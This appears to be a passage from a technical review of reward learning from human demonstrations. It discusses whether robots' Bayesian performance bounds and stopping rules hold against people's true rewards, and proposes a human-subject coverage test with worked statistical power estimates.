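People's judgements can go against the true reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments of robot behaviour. Each segment's total true reward was shown above the animation to help with close cases. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the segment with the lower total, because high-scoring behaviour can look clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

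Trinh and colleagues could have checked coverage by computing the robot's true normalised loss at each stop and comparing it with the bound. They knew each participant's reward in both tasks, and must have used it to count the suboptimal demonstrations. Eleven people and two tasks give 22 stops under the VaR rule, which is too few to establish 95% coverage. Even if all 22 bounds had held, the true rate could be as low as 87% (at 95% confidence). But 22 stops would be enough to detect a bound that often failed.

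Knowing the reward also rules out missing features as a source of error, because participants expressed what they wanted as weights on the robot's own features. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that assuming people and robots share features is a strong assumption, though common in research on human–robot interaction. It would fail for a person at home who dislikes seeing a cup pass over a laptop if the robot had no feature for that.

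For suboptimal demonstrators, they propose a calibration stage to estimate β before the demonstrations begin, like the one Ghosal and colleagues used. Calibration helps with some systematic biases as well as random noise. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β lowered regret for short-sighted people and for people who focus on the most intense moment. It did not help with optimists, because their best-fitting β changed a lot from one reward to another, so a value fitted on calibration rewards would transfer poorly to other rewards. Even when the fitted β was stable and matched the behaviour well, the learner could still do worse than one that knew the bias. This happened with a discount factor of 0.1, where almost every reward explained the person's choices equally well.

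### Studies since then

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked such a bound against people's true rewards. The newest theory and user studies each address half of the problem.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues prove that a learner can eventually reach a policy whose loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, which is the same condition as the VaR stopping rule. Their upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations is extremely loose. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ of 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion, while the best method in their simulation on a 100-square grid needed about 50. The limit is roughly proportional to 1/β², so overestimating the expert's care also lowers it. The researchers assume β is known and use simulated experts.

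User studies with assigned rewards mostly measure how close the inferred reward comes to the true one. In *CRED* (2026), participants made six comparisons of robot behaviours per task, following instructions that defined the true reward. In the tabletop task, the median correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.97, against 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a performance bound holds. In the two-feature example above, the true and inferred rewards have a correlation of 0.98 if the features vary independently and by the same amount, yet the robot does worse than chance with a bound of zero.

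*Asking Smarter Questions* also reports better recovery of a known reward in a user study. Its correction of the posterior would affect a stopping rule in opposite ways. The robot discards what it inferred about features that the person neglected, which would raise a VaR bound and keep it asking. It also pushes the weights of features that a language model considers irrelevant towards zero, which would lower the bound and let it stop sooner. That reduction would be wrong if the person cares about one of those features.

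Another way to decide when there is enough data is to watch the posterior narrow. In *A Bayesian Approach for Quantifying Data Scarcity when Modeling Human Behavior*, Hossain, Shen and colleagues (2023) simulated data sets of different sizes from their model and found the size that gives a chosen share of the information in the largest one. For a model of people with multiple sclerosis, they needed 807 samples to get 80% of the information in 10,000. A real data set of 707 samples had already passed the 80% target, so they concluded that it needed no more. This is a reasonable way to plan data collection if the model is right, but the posterior also narrows when the model is wrong.

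### A coverage test with people

A direct test would give people rewards to pursue, let the robot learn from them, and count how often its bound exceeded its true loss. Researchers have already worked out most of the practical steps. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), participants playing mushroom foragers learned to calculate each mushroom's tastiness from a reward function, then answered 30 questions spread over six reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues collected demonstrations from seven people under five rewards each, so they could compute 35 bounds from existing data if they kept the same robot environment and prior.

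The number of runs determines what such a test can detect. Suppose the experimenters do 100 runs and reject the bound if it fails ten times or more. A bound with true coverage of 95% would fail that often only 3% of the time, while one with coverage of 85% would do so 94% of the time. These figures assume independent runs, but if 20 people complete five runs each, each person's habits affect all five of their runs. With a correlation of 0.3 between failures of the same person, the 100 runs carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. For the same total, more people with fewer runs each would therefore give more information.

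The experimenters should draw the rewards at random from the robot's prior, because the calibration argument's 95% guarantee assumes this. They should also assign some of the rewards to many people each, because a bound can hold on average and still fail for nearly everyone with an unusual preference. They should record the bound after every demonstration and report separately how often it held when the robot stopped, since that is the only time anyone relies on it.

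To find out why a bound fails, the experimenters could analyse the same demonstrations once with a default β and once with a β fitted to the person's choices under other rewards. If the fitted β restored coverage, carelessness was probably the main problem. Otherwise, they would check the choice model next. In separate runs, the assigned reward could include a feature that the robot's list omits, as in the experiments of Bobu and colleagues. The experimenters could then measure how often the robot stops when it should have detected that a feature was missing.

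People may choose differently under an assigned reward than they would for themselves. Ghosal and colleagues say calibration has to "incept" a reward into someone's head, and they doubt that this works everywhere. A participant who calculates scores from displayed weights may choose more carefully than someone acting on their own wishes, or may make arithmetic mistakes that nobody makes about their own preferences. A study could check this by having the same people do a familiar task, first with an assigned reward and then as they please, and comparing how consistent their choices are. If they are much less consistent in the second case, the coverage measured with assigned rewards is probably too optimistic.
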